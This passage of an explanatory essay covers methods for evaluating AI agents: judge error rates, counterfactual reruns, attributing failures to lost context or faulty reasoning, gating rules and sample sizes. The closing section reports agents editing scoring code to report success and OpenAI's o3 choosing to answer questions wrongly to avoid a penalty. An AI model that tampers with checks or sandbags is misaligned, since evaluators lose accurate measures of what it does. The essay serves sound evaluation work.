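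Both rates matter because a fairly accurate judge can badly misstate the frequency of a rare failure. Suppose 5% of runs contain a failure, and the judge catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the clean runs. It will flag 9.5% of all runs, nearly twice the true rate, and half of its flags will be wrong. If the evaluator knows both error rates, the true rate can be recovered:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

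Here that is (9.5 − 5)/(95 − 5), or 5%. For a rare and severe event, such as a deleted database, Kirgis and colleagues put more weight on avoiding misses, since people can easily check the few runs the judge flags.

### Testing a cause by rerunning

Even perfect labels show only what happened in a run, not why it failed. In *MASIF*, 75.2% of failed runs by teams of agents contained a local error, but so did 54.3% of successful ones. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark of very long software tasks in which none of the 71 runs with a compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compaction may have caused those failures, or runs that were already going badly may have lasted long enough to need it.

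To separate these explanations, the evaluator can restart the failed run from a checkpoint and make one change, either restoring a lost fact, restating a rule or correcting one reasoning step. The effect of the correction is its success rate minus that of a rerun with no change, as in the tests by Canale and Soulis. Chen similarly put a lost rule back into GLM-5.1's summary.

Corrected and unchanged reruns have to start at the same step. Canale and Soulis kept only failed runs that rarely succeeded when restarted unchanged from the agent's first irreversible action. These reruns succeeded 3.5% of the time on average, compared with 27.7% when the same runs were restarted unchanged from random steps. Selecting runs for their low success rate at the irreversible action exaggerates this gap. But a correction late in a run could still look effective if the evaluator compared it with unchanged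 reruns from the start.

The correction also must not give away the answer. It can restore a fact, such as "the income is $142,000", but adding "the ratio is too high" would also supply the inference. Canale and Soulis allow only a replacement action, such as opening a document or issuing a refund, and delete any explanatory text in it. Even a neutral reminder may prompt the agent to recheck its work, so another useful control is to add irrelevant text of the same length.

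Restoring a missing fact to the prompt may not undo damage the agent has already done. If the applicant's income drops out of the prompt and the agent records the wrong risk class in the lender's database, it will still find that entry after the evaluator restores the income figure. To measure the full effect of losing the figure, the evaluator has to restart the run from a point before it was lost.

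### When two faults interact

Suppose a summary has dropped the applicant's income, and the agent has also left a $1,500 car payment out of the monthly debts, recording $4,700 instead of $6,200. The agent approves the loan. The evaluator restarts the run just before the decision under four conditions:

| Condition | Success rate | Gain over plain rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 20% | none |
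| Income restored | 55% | 35 points |
| Debt total corrected | 45% | 25 points |
| Both | 90% | 70 points |

Plain reruns sometimes succeed because the agent reopens the documents and finds both problems. Restoring the income doesn't always help, because the debts are still wrong and the resulting ratio of 39.7% is below the limit.

The separate gains add up to 60 points, but making both corrections gains 70. The difference is the interaction:

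90 − 55 − 45 + 20 = 10 points

The share of the failure due to memory therefore has no single value, because it depends on which error the evaluator corrects first, and nothing in the experiment makes one order more correct than the other. If the evaluator restores the income first, doing so adds 35 of the 70 points, or 50%. If the evaluator corrects the debts first, restoring the income then adds 45 points, or 64%.

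Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, handles this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages over all possible orders. It would assign 40 points to memory and 30 to reasoning, or 57% and 43%. Shah's program recovered the expected split in a synthetic case with two interacting steps. However, the Shapley value is a convention for dividing the joint gain. A developer learns more from the four success rates, which show that fixing memory is the better first step and that correcting the debts then adds 35 points instead of 25.

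The gains from correcting steps separately can also add up to more than the gain from correcting them together. If a run fails only when two steps both go wrong, correcting either one makes the run succeed, so adding the two gains counts the same success twice.

### What reruns of real systems have found

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of lost information in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*. They examined 197 compactions in 82 runs on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps. For each compaction, they continued the run nine times with the full earlier context and nine times with the summary, with further compaction turned off.

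Most of the 67 compactions in failed runs did no measurable harm; 43 left the chance of success unchanged, 20 lowered it and 4 raised it. In successful runs, 27 of the 130 compactions also lowered it. With nine reruns per condition, a difference of one or two successes may be due to chance. The 11 compactions that lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points are stronger evidence that a few bad summaries cause most of the harm.

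*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses a version that needs less computation. It keeps the run fixed up to one decision, edits only the prompt for that decision and samples the decision again. The method distinguishes information that is missing, degraded, buried among other text or mixed with misleading material. It can show that the missing income changed the next decision, but not whether the run would have succeeded.

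*MASIF* reran failed runs with steps corrected by a language model and compared them with unchanged reruns. It used 50 failed runs from each of seven combinations of agent system and benchmark. The success rate was 23 to 46 percentage points higher with the corrections than without them in four combinations, and the corrections had no clear effect in the other three.

Those plain reruns cast doubt on some other results. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edited a plan or an instruction in failed runs by teams of agents and let the runs continue. This rescued 49% of the failures of a system called AG2 on GSMPlus, a set of math problems. With the same system and problems, *MASIF* rescued 42.1% of failures by rerunning them without changes and 49.4% by repairing a step. The two studies may have used different models and runs, but luck could account for much of *DoVer*'s 49%. On harder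 tasks, *DoVer* rescued 18–28% of failed attempts. Its edits confirmed or refuted 30–60% of its explanations for the failures.

The closest study to the four-condition example is *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted a false fact in a chatbot's answer, and it could then spread through the bot's stored memory and through the conversation. They later repaired the memory, the conversation, both or neither.

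| Repair | How much more often the bot repeated the false fact than in a clean chat |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points |
| Conversation only | 12.9 points |
| Memory only | 5.3 points |
| Both | 0.3 points |

The separate repairs removed 4.9 and 12.5 points, which add up to almost the 17.5 points removed by both together, so it is fair to attribute about 70% of the effect in this test to memory. In the paper's other tests, the interaction was mostly negative or near zero. The bot used a small model and did no multi-step work, so an evaluator can't assume that gains will add up the same way for an agent handling loans.

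Reruns take a lot of compute. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 continuations per failed run to trace how the chance of success changed over the run. Even so, their simulations suggest that the full procedure finds the exact step with the largest drop in that chance only 28% of the time.

Testing a named correction is simpler but still takes many reruns. With 100 reruns per condition, the 35-point gain from restoring the income has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. The 10-point interaction has a margin of 17 points, so it could easily be zero. Reducing that margin to 10 points takes about 290 reruns per condition, or about 1,150 in total. For most developers, spreading the reruns over many failed runs is more useful because it shows how often a fix would help, rather than precisely explaining one failure.

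### Profile, weighted average or gate

Suppose two agents, C and D, each handle 1,000 insurance claims. A wrong decision costs $4,000 on average. The worst violation is paying a valid claim into a bank account the agent hasn't verified, which costs $20,000 on average because some of the money goes to fraudsters.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions from lost information | 40 | 10 |
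| Wrong decisions from faulty reasoning | 30 | 30 |
| Correct decisions paid into an unverified account | 0 | 5 |
| Success rate | 93% | 96% |
| Average cost of failures per claim | $280 | $260 |
| Gate: no unverified payments | pass | fail |

The first three rows are a failure profile. C's developer can use it to see that memory needs work, and D's developer to see that account checks need enforcing, but an insurer can't use it to decide between the agents. If an agent loses a fact in 10% of runs and breaks a rule in 10%, the share of runs with a failure could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, depending on how often both happen in the same run. The evaluator should therefore also report the share of runs with any failure.

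A failure profile can also reflect the mix of tests more than the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a safety benchmark in which 84.9% of successful attacks reached the agent through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the labeled test cases delivered the attack that way, so the high share doesn't show that the agent was especially vulnerable to it. An evaluation should therefore divide the number of failures of each type by the number of cases where that failure could have occurred. For example, it should report wrong guesses as a share of the cases that called for a referral.

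The average cost is a weighted average. It ranks D best but doesn't show that D's lower cost depends on accepting five unverified payments. The ranking also depends on the weights, and C would be cheaper if an unverified payment cost more than $24,000. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the organizations deploying agents know best which risks matter and what they can tolerate, so the insurer should help set these figures.

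The gate rejects D however well it does otherwise. The gated success rate only drops individual runs, so an agent with some serious violations can still score well. A gate on the whole agent doesn't show whether D made 5 unverified payments or 500, or how good C's decisions are. If the gate covered every minor rule, such as one against combining text with a tool call, it would reject almost every agent.

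A gate is right when no number of good decisions can make up for a violation, either because the harm is irreversible and falls on someone who didn't accept the risk, or because the law forbids the action outright. A weighted average is better for failures that the insurer can correct and pay for. An insurer can use all three methods by applying a gate to a few severe violations, ranking the remaining agents by cost, and giving developers the profile.

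### How many runs the evaluation needs

The number of independent runs needed to estimate a failure rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a 5% rate and a margin of 2 points, this gives 456, or about 460 runs.

| Goal | Independent runs needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a 5% failure rate to within 2 points | about 460 |
| Estimate it to within 1 point | about 1,820 |
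| Distinguish a 5% rate from an 8% rate, with an 80% chance of success | about 1,060 per agent |
| Show with no violations that the true rate is below 1% | about 300 |
| Show with no violations that it is below 0.1% | about 3,000 |

An agent with a true violation rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation, so 300 clean runs don't rule out a rate of about 1%. For an insurer with 100,000 claims a year, that rate would mean 1,000 violations a year. If the check misses half of all violations, the same result is consistent with a true rate of 2%. Requiring zero violations can also reject an agent that meets a 1% limit, since an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would have a 78% chance of at least one violation in 300 runs.

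These numbers assume that the runs are independent, but repeated attempts at the same file tend to end the same way. With *m* attempts per file and a correlation of ρ between them, the equivalent number of independent runs is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, ten attempts at each of 46 files give 460 runs but are equivalent to only 84 independent runs, and the margin grows from 2 points to 4.7. Adding files is therefore usually better than adding attempts. Peng and colleagues recommend estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, which keeps related runs together.

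Comparing many rates produces false alarms. Comparing four agents in pairs on five failure types takes 30 comparisons. If each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 79%. Correcting for this roughly doubles the number of runs needed to detect a real difference. Canale and Soulis used 62 failed runs, and even the 19-point gap between the best and worst models was not significant after correction. An evaluator should choose a few important comparisons in advance and treat the rest as hypotheses for another test.

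To limit cost, an evaluator can apply the program checks to every run, use the judge on a random sample and any suspicious runs, and rerun only some of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs is cheaper than running more tests, because a judge processes a run only a few times while the agent calls its model at every step. They give no cost figures, and very long runs are expensive to read even once.

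### Agents trained to pass the checks

Developers who train an agent on these checks may raise its scores without making it more reliable. An agent rewarded for stating the required facts could learn to copy every figure in the file into its letter, whether or not it used them. Penalizing errors doesn't always reduce them. *MASIF* trained agents with a penalty for local errors in seven setups. Accuracy rose in six of them, but errors per task, weighted by severity, fell in only three.

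Agents can also interfere with the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases of agents changing the scoring code to report success. In another case, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because it would be penalized for scoring too high. The checks therefore need to run where the agent can't change them, and a low score may understate what the agent can do.

Evaluators can keep some cases and checks out of training. If an agent improves on the checks used in training but not on the others, it has probably learned to satisfy those particular checks. A check that changes the income in a saved prompt is harder to game than one that searches the letter for a figure, because the agent has to make a different decision when the income changes. The held-out cases become less useful if developers repeatedly use them to choose between versions, so evaluators must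 keep writing new ones.
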